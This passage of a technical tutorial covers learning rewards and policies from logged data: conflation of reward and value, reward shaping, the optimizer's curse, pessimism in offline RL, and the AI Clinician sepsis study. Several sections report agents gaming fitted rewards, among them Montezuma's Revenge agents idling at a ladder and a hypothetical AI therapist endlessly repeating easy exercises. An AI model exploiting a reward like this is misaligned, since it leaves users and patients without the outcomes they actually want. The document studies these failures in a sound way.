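Here $s'$ is the next state. For X the two values are 2 and 10, and for Y both are 4. The trainer has to know who will act later. If a hospital automates only its admissions and the same physicians keep treating the patients, 2 is the right figure for X. If the agent makes both choices, X is better than Y if the agent gets the second one right more than 40% of the time.

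### Valuing the last decision first

Medical statisticians face this problem when a patient receives several treatments in turn. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe a solution called backward induction:

1. Estimate the average outcome of each option at the last decision, given the patient's history. In the example, the right choice yields 10 and the other yields 0.
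2. Replace each logged outcome with the estimate for the best last option. Every case that began with X now counts as 10, whatever the old decision-maker did next.
3. Fit the previous decision to these new figures, which gives 10 for X and 4 for Y. Repeat until the first decision.

In their simulated example of 500 patients and two treatment decisions, the recorded outcomes averaged 999. The fitted models predicted an average of 1,059 if every patient had received the best second treatment, and 1,114 if every patient had received the best first and second treatments.

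The method requires coverage and no hidden confounding at every stage. Wang and Tom also warn that a simple regression can fit an early stage badly even when it fits the last one well, because taking the best later option makes the relationship strongly nonlinear.

A trainer can instead apply propensity weights to both decisions. If the log has 1,000 cases, 500 began with X and only 100 of those continued with the right choice. That sequence had a propensity of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so each of the 100 cases counts ten times, and the estimate for the sequence is 10. Weighting only the first decision would still give 2.

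### Step scores for written reasoning

Developers of language models face the same problem when they score each step of a written solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a widely used method in which a model completes a partial solution several times and the developer counts how many completions reach the correct answer. According to *SCAN* (2025), a scoring model trained on these counts learns only how likely the completing model is to succeed from that step, which can differ greatly from the step's correctness.

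If the completing model can finish successfully from a correct step only 20% of the time, the step scores 0.2, just as X scores 2. A wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects the mistake later. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also distinguishes checking a step from predicting future success. The counts are also noisy. With eight completions that each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 17% chance that none succeeds.

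Some methods also reward progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one by Setlur and colleagues that adds a term for how much a step improves on the previous one under a reference model. That term still depends on how well the reference model can use the step.

### When people choose for what comes next

Trainers can also fit a reward to people's choices. This avoids crediting an action with whatever the old policy did next, but people choose partly because of what they expect to happen next. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream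 in the second.

Marklund and colleagues call a fitted reward conflated if it mixes the true reward of a state with the value of being there. Formally, $\hat r$ conflates the reward $r$ and the value $V_*$ if, for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The degree of conflation is $\beta$. The constants $c$ and $k$ appear because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere does not change which policy has the highest average reward per step. $V_*(s)$ is the best policy's expected total reward above that long-run average when it starts from $s$.

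Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step of reaching an instrumental goal, where each step gives a reward of $-1$. It can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 per step. The table sets the value of the common state to zero:

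| State | True reward | Value | Fitted reward, $\beta = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

The fitted reward is still far higher at the terminal goal than at the others, but an agent that maximises it will never go there, because staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31 per step in fitted reward and the full cycle earns 1.24. At $\beta = 0.12$, the cycle would still earn more.

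Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ make the worst policy the only one that maximises the fitted reward. In the example, the threshold for the degree of conflation works out to roughly $\epsilon + 1/M$. With a reward of 1,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of moving on, just over 0.2% is enough.

A second theorem shows how ordinary preference learning produces conflation. Suppose a person compares short runs by their bootstrapped return, which is the reward received during the run plus the value of the state where it ends. The trainer assumes the person compared partial returns, which leave out that final value. If each comparison is between single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons together link every state, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the person's value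 function plus a constant, because the trainer's formula has no separate term for the value the person expects after the run.

This is complete conflation, with $\beta = 1$. In the example, staying at the instrumental goal then earns a fitted reward of 16.8 per step, compared with 2.1 for the cycle. Comparing longer runs would produce a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

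- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They prove the result only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real fitted rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

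But the pattern does occur in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on a fitted reward, and the agents stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward fitted to transcripts of their work might give credit for each short success. Since a cured patient supplies no more of these successes, the AI therapist could keep repeating the one-minute exercise.

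### When extra reward is harmless

Rewarding useful intermediate steps can also speed up learning, because an agent that gets credit only at the final goal may take a long time to find it. This is called reward shaping. It is safe if the extra reward depends on a change of position, so that the agent cannot collect it again by staying put. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the condition. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

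$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. Adding this bonus leaves the best policies unchanged in any environment. They also proved that no other form of bonus for moving between states guarantees this without further assumptions. Over a run of $T$ steps the bonuses largely cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

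The starting state is the same for every policy, and the term for the last state shrinks to nothing in a long discounted run.

In the three-state example, which has no discounting, the designer could use each state's value as its potential. Reaching the instrumental goal then adds 16.8, moving on adds 2.1, and returning to the common state subtracts 18.9, so the bonuses cancel over a cycle. Staying at the instrumental goal adds nothing, so it still earns −1 per step, and the full cycle remains the best policy.

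Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions for this guarantee:

- The bonus must be an addition to the task's own reward. A learned reward that replaces the task reward has no such guarantee unless its designer proves one separately.
- In a task that never ends, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits.
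- In a task that ends, the potential of the final state must not depend on what the agent did. The usual choice is zero.
- If the potential changes during training, each bonus must use the version in force when the agent left the old state and the version in force when it reached the new one.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why a nonzero potential at the final state can change which policy is best. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so the final potential stays in the return.

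Rewards written by language models usually lack this structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses given at every step can favor longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which runs score best.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that treating people's judgments as rewards is often less harmful than it sounds. If people judge by regret but the trainer assumes they judge by partial return, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, which is each action's negative regret. With an exact fit, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so maximising the total score leads to the same policies as maximising the true reward. In simulations, agents learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward, because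 each action's score already reflects its long-term effects.

This result is compatible with the theorem on conflation, and both can start from the same choices. If chance plays no part, regret and bootstrapped return give the same ranking to two single-step runs that begin in the same state. But Marklund and colleagues fit one number to each state, so an agent collects the value of a promising state again at every step it spends there. An advantage depends on both the state and the action, so at the instrumental goal, moving on can score 0 while staying scores −2.1.

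The protection is lost if the best score in some state is not zero. Preferences between runs of equal length cannot determine whether the best scores are zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If the best scores are too high, the agent gains by prolonging the task, and if they are too low, it gains by ending the task early. The paper recommends including comparisons in which runs continue past the end of the task with zero reward. This moved the best scores closer to zero but not all the way. It is simpler to choose the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, without adding up scores over time.

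### Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

A trainer who fits a reward to behavior also has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. In the log with actions X and Y, the old decision-maker chose the option worth 10 only 20% of the time. Those choices fit two explanations: the decision-maker may have wanted the 10 and been bad at getting it, or may have preferred the other option for a reason that the payoffs do not capture.

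*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gave an early general statement of this problem. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward the person wants and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward. Watching the same person in more situations does not necessarily help.

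A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but some very simple explanations are useless:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner-reward pair. All three explanations are close to the shortest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases would be much longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in such an account leaves the behavior the same and the length almost unchanged, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

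They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and cannot get these from observation alone. A common assumption is that people make random mistakes, and make serious mistakes less often. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. Other researchers have modeled particular biases, such as a preference for immediate rewards, or have started from nearly rational behavior and learned how people depart from it.

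Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, allow for people having false beliefs about what will happen next. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that moving off the left edge of a grid brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. The person will prefer runs that go left. A trainer who knows the true map and interprets these choices as reflecting advantages will infer a large reward at the left edge.

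Their method jointly fits a reward $r$ and a value $V$, using the bootstrapped return. The two can be distinguished from the data because a state's reward counts whenever a run passes through it, but its value counts only if the run ends there. The mistaken belief then raises the value of the left edge but not its reward. If people ignore what comes next, the method still recovers a suitable reward.

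The accompanying theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because it makes the kind of assumptions they call for. It assumes that some reward function describes what the person wants, and that the person prefers one short run to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the future they imagine following the second. These assumptions allow the person to have false beliefs about the environment, but not to favor whichever run appears first.

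### Telling reward from value in a fitted model

A trainer can start by looking for loops, which are sequences of steps that return the agent to where it started. If a loop achieves nothing but has a positive total fitted reward, the agent can collect that reward forever. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tested this on 90 small grid worlds by comparing agents that maximised the total of the fitted scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the better agent was the one predicted. The prediction was based on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was one the agent should finish. A positive loop can be correct, as in the three-state example, where the full cycle truly earns 19, so a person has to check what the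 loop achieves.

Comparing runs that end in the same state also helps, because the value of that state cancels out. In Montezuma's Revenge, the trainer could show raters one run that climbs the ladder and waits at the top for ten steps, and another that waits at the bottom for ten steps before climbing. If the fitted model scores the first run much higher and the raters have no preference, the model is treating being at the top of the ladder as valuable in itself.

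A more direct test is to change what follows an action. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the correct reward for chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The trainer can set up a position in which capturing the queen lets the opponent checkmate immediately. If the fitted reward still gives credit for the capture, it has learned to reward a means of winning that does not work in that position.

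The trainer can compare logged results from cases in which different people made the later decisions. Suppose a second decision-maker gets the choice after X right 60% of the time. X then averages 6 in that person's cases and 2 in the first decision-maker's, while Y averages 4 in both. If the two handled similar cases, the gap between 2 and 6 comes from what they did after X.

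## How errors grow when a policy is optimised against a fitted reward

A fitted reward still contains errors after a trainer has corrected for confounding and for the old policy's later choices. These errors may be small across the whole log, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward favours actions whose estimates are too high, so the errors no longer cancel out. The problem grows when the policy makes many choices in a row, and it can become permanent when its own decisions supply the next training log.

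### Picking the best-looking option

Suppose a log contains 25 results for each of ten options, and every option has a true success rate of 0.5. Each observed success rate then has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the option that looks best will have an observed success rate of about 0.65 but will still succeed only half the time if it is adopted.

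Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected shortfall grows with the number of options. With 30 options instead of ten, the highest estimate would be about 0.70. More data reduces the shortfall. With ten options and 2,500 results for each, the highest estimate would be about 0.515.

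The overestimate also shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The gaps and overestimates below are in standard errors:

| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
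| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If all the options are equally good, the policy does worse than estimated, but no other choice would have done better. Losses become likely when the log contains much more evidence about some options than others. Suppose one option has succeeded in 60% of 2,500 trials. Ten others have a true success rate of 50%, but the log contains only four trials of each. Each has a 31% chance of showing three or four successes, so there is a 98% chance that at least one looks better than the proven option. A policy that picks the option with the highest average will then switch to one of the ten, lowering its success rate by ten percentage points.

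A policy optimised against a fitted reward makes this kind of comparison in every situation it meets. An overall accuracy test may not reveal the problem, because it averages over all the logged actions. In the example with ten equal options, the average error across the options is zero, but the error for the chosen option is 0.15.

### Many choices in a row

Now suppose a task has ten steps, each with ten new options like those in the first example. If each success gives a reward of 1, any policy earns 5 on average. A trainer who adds up the highest estimate at each step will predict about 6.5.

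Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning methods, takes a maximum like this in every update. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, the method moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The same estimates determine which next action looks best and how much it is worth, so an action with a lucky estimate gets chosen and then counted at its inflated value. The result raises $Q(s,a)$, which may in turn be the maximum for the state before. Overestimates therefore spread backwards through the task.

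Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite an early calculation by Thrun and Schwartz. If the errors are uniformly random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, each target can be too high by as much as

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions. With ten actions and no discounting, that is 82% of the largest possible error. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that the source of the errors does not matter. If $m$ actions have the same true value, and their estimates are right on average but have a root-mean-square error of $e$, the highest estimate is at least $e/\sqrt{m-1}$ too high. For ten actions and a typical error of 0.3, the overestimate is at least 0.1.

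They then tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 49 Atari games, and it overestimated its own performance in all of them. Overestimation does not always harm the policy, since raising every value by the same amount leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. DQN learned to play Pong optimally despite slightly inflated values. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply.

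### What horizon and coverage do to the error

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an exact formula for how errors at single steps add up. Let $\hat Q$ be the fitted value function for a policy $\pi$. Its error at one step is the gap between its estimate and the reward plus its own estimate for the next step:

$$\delta(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi)\big]$$

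If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected return and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return that $\hat Q$ predicts, then

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big]$$

The average covers the states and actions that the new policy visits, with less weight on later steps. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective length of the task, which is 10 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

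The trainer can estimate the size of the error only on the log, which contains a different mix of states and actions. Let $\delta_{\text{log}}$ be the root-mean-square error there. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy produces them to how often they appear in the log. Then

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\;\delta_{\text{log}}$$

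If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy's return can exceed 10. With an error of 0.05 per step, the predicted return is off by at most 0.5 if the new policy matches the log ($C = 1$). If the new policy relies on something a hundred times rarer in the log, the limit rises to 5, half the possible range. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller.

Horizon and coverage also determine how much data a trainer needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a sufficient number of records, for a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $H$ steps, of the order of

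$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H^2\,C^*}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $C^*$ is the ratio for the best policy and $\epsilon$ is the loss that the trainer will accept. Doubling the number of steps quadruples this number, as does halving the acceptable loss. If the log lacks an action that the best policy needs, $C^*$ is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logging policy. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), coverage is usually a tighter constraint than the complexity of the model. Even a linear model with five features can need an enormous log if $C^*$ is 10,000.

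The effect of a long horizon depends on whether different runs pass through the same states. Propensity weighting for whole runs uses only the runs that match the new policy at every step. If the logging policy took the right action half the time, that is one ten-step run in 1,024. In an example from Jiang and Xie, the task has only one state, to which the agent always returns. A log of 1,024 runs then contains about 5,120 steps with the right action, and a method that estimates values step by step can use them all. For that method $C$ is 2. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state instead, the ratio at the last step is 1,024 and the step-by-step method has no advantage.

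Step-by-step methods can also diverge, meaning that repeated fitting makes their estimates grow without limit. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this can happen even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true values exactly.

### Retraining on the policy's own decisions

New data could correct many of these errors, but a deployed policy chooses which data it collects. Suppose an agent knows that its standard option succeeds 50% of the time, and it tries a new one that really succeeds 60% of the time. The agent drops the new option as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, and never tries it again. Let $x$ be the probability that this ever happens. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and the agent drops the option immediately. If the first trial succeeds, the failures have to draw level and then get ahead, and each of these happens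 with probability $x$. So

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$$

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The smaller one applies because an option that succeeds more often than it fails tends to build up a lead and sometimes never loses it. The agent therefore abandons the better option two thirds of the time, and then loses ten percentage points on every later decision.

The agent corrects the opposite mistake, overrating an option, because it keeps using the option and collecting evidence against it. If the new option really succeeded only 40% of the time, the agent would be certain to drop it eventually, after five trials on average. An early run of successes would only delay this.

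This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect occurs even if the learner only tries an option less often after bad results, without giving it up completely.

In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the samples is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten further samples shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one further sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

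Denrell proved that the average is too low for any payoff distribution if better early results always lead to more samples, and too high if they always lead to fewer. Bayesian learners, who take account of the sample size, avoid this bias only partly. Their estimates are right on average across options, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of the learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling an option, but remains if the learner drops it.

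Averaging the results in such a log tends to underrate the options that the old policy tended to avoid, even though every record is accurate. Retraining can then reinforce the mistake. In the hospital example, where nobody recorded severity, a policy of treating no one would produce a log with no treated patients, so later versions could not learn that treatment works.

Language models can lose options in a similar way. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a 2026 blog post by Tianwei Ni, describes models that developers first train to imitate a fixed set of examples and then improve by reinforcement learning. Imitation makes behaviors missing from the examples unlikely. Reinforcement learning then mostly changes how often the model uses behaviors it already has, so a useful approach missing from the examples may never appear.

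### Separate data for choosing and scoring

The simplest protection against the optimizer's curse is to choose an option with one part of the data and score it with the rest. In the example with ten equal options, the trainer could use 13 results per option to choose and 12 to score. The chosen option's score would then average its true rate of 0.50. Splitting the data makes both the choice and the score noisier, and the score would have a standard error of 0.14.

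Double Q-learning applies this idea to every update. It trains two value functions on different experiences and uses one to choose the next action and the other to score it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

A lucky error in $Q_1$ can still determine which action is chosen, but it no longer inflates that action's estimated value. The method can underestimate the best action's value, because the action with the highest $Q_1$ estimate is sometimes inferior, and $Q_2$ then estimates its lower value without bias.

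Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this to neural networks with a shortcut, using an older copy of the same network to do the scoring. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester.

However, an older copy shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the shortcut version still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions that shared most of one network but learned from different batches of experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Using two separate networks, each with its own store of experience, reduced overestimation much further but made the agent play substantially worse. Accurate values are therefore not enough for a good policy, since each network also needs enough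 varied data.

A trainer can also correct the estimates without splitting the data by using Bayesian methods to pull them towards a typical value, as Smith and Winkler recommend. Suppose similar options usually succeed about half the time, and the trainer gives this knowledge the weight of 20 trials. An option with 3 successes in 4 trials then scores 13/24, or 54%, while the option that succeeded in 60% of 2,500 trials stays at about 60%. The ranking is now right, but it depends on how much weight the trainer gives the prior knowledge.

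### Pessimism

Pessimism scores each action by a low estimate of its worth, which is lower where the log has less data. For success rates, a common choice is the lower end of the Wilson interval. With an observed rate $\hat p$ from $n$ trials, it is

$$L = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. The table applies it to the earlier choice between a proven option and little-tried ones:

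| Record | Observed rate | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 successes in 2,500 trials | 60% | 58% |
| 3 successes in 4 trials | 75% | 30% |
| 4 successes in 4 trials | 100% | 51% |
| 27 successes in 36 trials | 75% | 59% |

No option with only four trials can beat the proven option, so the mistake that was 98% likely becomes impossible. An option that keeps succeeding 75% of the time overtakes the proven option after about 36 trials.

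Jiang and Xie show why this works. Let $a^*$ be the best option, $\hat a$ the one with the highest pessimistic score, and $R$ the true success rate. If every option's true rate is at least its pessimistic score, then $R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$, and so

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - L(a^*)$$

The loss depends only on how much the method underrates the best option. If the proven option is the best one, the loss is at most about two percentage points, however many poorly tested alternatives the log contains. The trainer needs a stricter interval when there are many options, because each added option raises the chance that at least one score is too high.

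In tasks with many steps, pessimism also lowers the demands on coverage. A method that trusts its estimates needs a log that covers every policy it might choose, since a gap anywhere could produce an inflated value. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), a method that aims to match the best policy needs coverage only of the states and actions which that policy visits. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a bound for single decisions based on a fitted reward. The pessimistic policy loses at most

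$$2\sqrt{C^*-1}\;\times\;\text{error of the fitted reward}$$

With a typical error of 0.05 and $C^* = 5$, the loss is at most 0.2.

That method requires the trainer to know the size of the error and the coverage of every policy. In longer tasks, coverage depends on how the environment responds to the new policy, which the trainer usually does not know. Jiang and Xie describe a method without this requirement, in which the trainer keeps every value function that fits the log acceptably and scores each policy by the lowest return any of them predicts.

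Pessimism about missing data does not protect against a fitted reward that is wrong about actions in the log. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which a model fitted to preferences estimates the reward for one step at 3 instead of its true value of 2. An agent that combines parts of different logged runs then builds a path through that step and prefers it to a better path that appears in full in the log. Both parts of the new path are also in the log, so a penalty for unfamiliar actions would not stop the agent. Their remedy is to keep the policy close to complete logged runs with high returns early in training, and to give the estimated action values more influence later.

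### The case against pessimism

The main objection to pessimism is that it keeps the new policy close to the old one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained on standard logs in which the rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The agents often did much better than the policy that had produced the log, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. This happened with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

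Li and colleagues explain this with a grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs ended when the agent touched the lava, and the longest runs were those that reached the key. A pessimistic method assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recorded run. It therefore favored long runs and learned to reach the key even when the rewards contained no information about the key.

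This tendency to stay within the data has been called a survival instinct. It is useful when the log contains mostly sensible and safe behavior. But if staying close to the log conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward may not lead to good behavior.

The finding also weakens a common kind of evidence for fitted rewards, because a policy may perform well after pessimistic training due to the log rather than the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training a second policy with wrong rewards for comparison. If it performs equally well, the first policy's performance is not evidence that the fitted reward is accurate.

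In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (ICML 2026), Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether pessimism should be the default. They consider an agent that will make 100 choices between two options. One option succeeds half the time, and the log contains no trials of the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always takes the familiar option and gets 50 successes on average.

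Their alternative trains the agent on many models of the environment that all fit the log, so that it learns to test the unknown option and respond to what it finds. A simple version would try the unknown option ten times and keep it if it succeeds more than five times. If the option's true success rate is 80%, the agent gets about 79 successes in total. If the rate is 20%, it gets about 47, only about three fewer than it would have got without the test.

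Without a penalty, some other safeguard has to control overestimation. Ni and colleagues use long simulated runs. An estimate based on $h$ simulated steps is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^h\, Q(s_h, a_h)$$

The last term is the most likely to be inflated, and discounting shrinks it as $h$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 10 adds 9.5 to the total after 5 steps but 0.8 after 256. Long simulations can drift from reality, so the method trains 100 models and stops a simulated run when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. When Ni and colleagues made this rule stricter, which shortened the runs, the average score on one group of 12 simulated walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

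Their method, NEUBAY, had the best average result to date on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best pessimistic methods had higher averages on all four groups of tasks. On the walking tasks the difference was small, 80.1 against 83.6. On a set of maze tasks it was large, 28.8 against 64.9. The kind of log made a clear difference:

| Kind of log | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality behavior | 11 | 5 |
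| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

A penalty still helped on some datasets, raising the score on one from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common in the field, but a hospital with only old records could not do it.

The choice between the two approaches depends on how the policy will be used after training. In the blog post, Ni accepts pessimism for policies used without further learning, and for fields such as healthcare and finance where trying an unfamiliar action may be unacceptable. The objection to pessimism is stronger when the policy will keep learning, because early pessimism can rule out options that later experience would have shown to be good.

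### Continued exploration

Someone has to keep trying a discarded option to find out whether it was any good, because neither pessimism nor separate scoring data will show this. Jiang and Xie note that companies that use logs for single decisions, such as recommendations, often add a small amount of randomness to their choices to make the data useful later.

Suppose the agent that dropped the 60% option makes 10,000 further decisions and assigns a random 5% of them to that option. The 500 trials would measure its success rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, enough to distinguish 60% from 50%. Switching back would then add about 1,000 successes per 10,000 decisions. If the option's true rate were 40%, the trials would produce about 50 fewer successes than the agent's current option would have.

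Trainers should fix the number of random trials in advance and analyse those trials separately from the agent's other choices. The average result of the trials is then free of the bias that Denrell describes, because early results cannot affect how many trials follow.

Waiting longer before dropping a new option also helps. If the agent waited until failures outnumbered successes by five, it would drop the 60% option only 13% of the time, down from 67%. But it would also keep an option with a 40% success rate for 25 trials on average, five times as long as before. That may be acceptable for a recommendation or a choice of software tool, but much less so for a treatment that could harm patients.

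## A worked case: stroke treatment learned from hospital records

A 2026 study tested a stroke treatment policy learned from old hospital records. The first results were promising, but almost nothing remained of them after further evaluation. The study's methods address problems found with the AI Clinician, an earlier system for treating sepsis.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is organ failure caused by a severe infection. Physicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for a given patient are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a policy built from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one hospital. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. The reward was positive if the patient survived for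 90 days and negative if not. The researchers trained 500 versions, kept the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

They estimated the policy's value by propensity weighting of whole hospital stays. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median value was 56.9 for the physicians' treatment and 84.5 for the policy. The policy's value implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who did. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose physicians had given doses close to those the policy recommended.

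Neither kind of evidence is reliable. A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had tried both on a similar policy, using sepsis records from the same database (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). Three of them also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment throughout, so the others had no weight in the estimate. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. One weighting method gave its top ranking to a policy of never giving either treatment, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither.

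Comparing mortality with the gap between actual and recommended doses was no better. The learned policy, random treatment and no treatment all produced the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the treatment that survivors received. Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The records had no examples of such patients going untreated, so there was no evidence to contradict an optimistic estimate.

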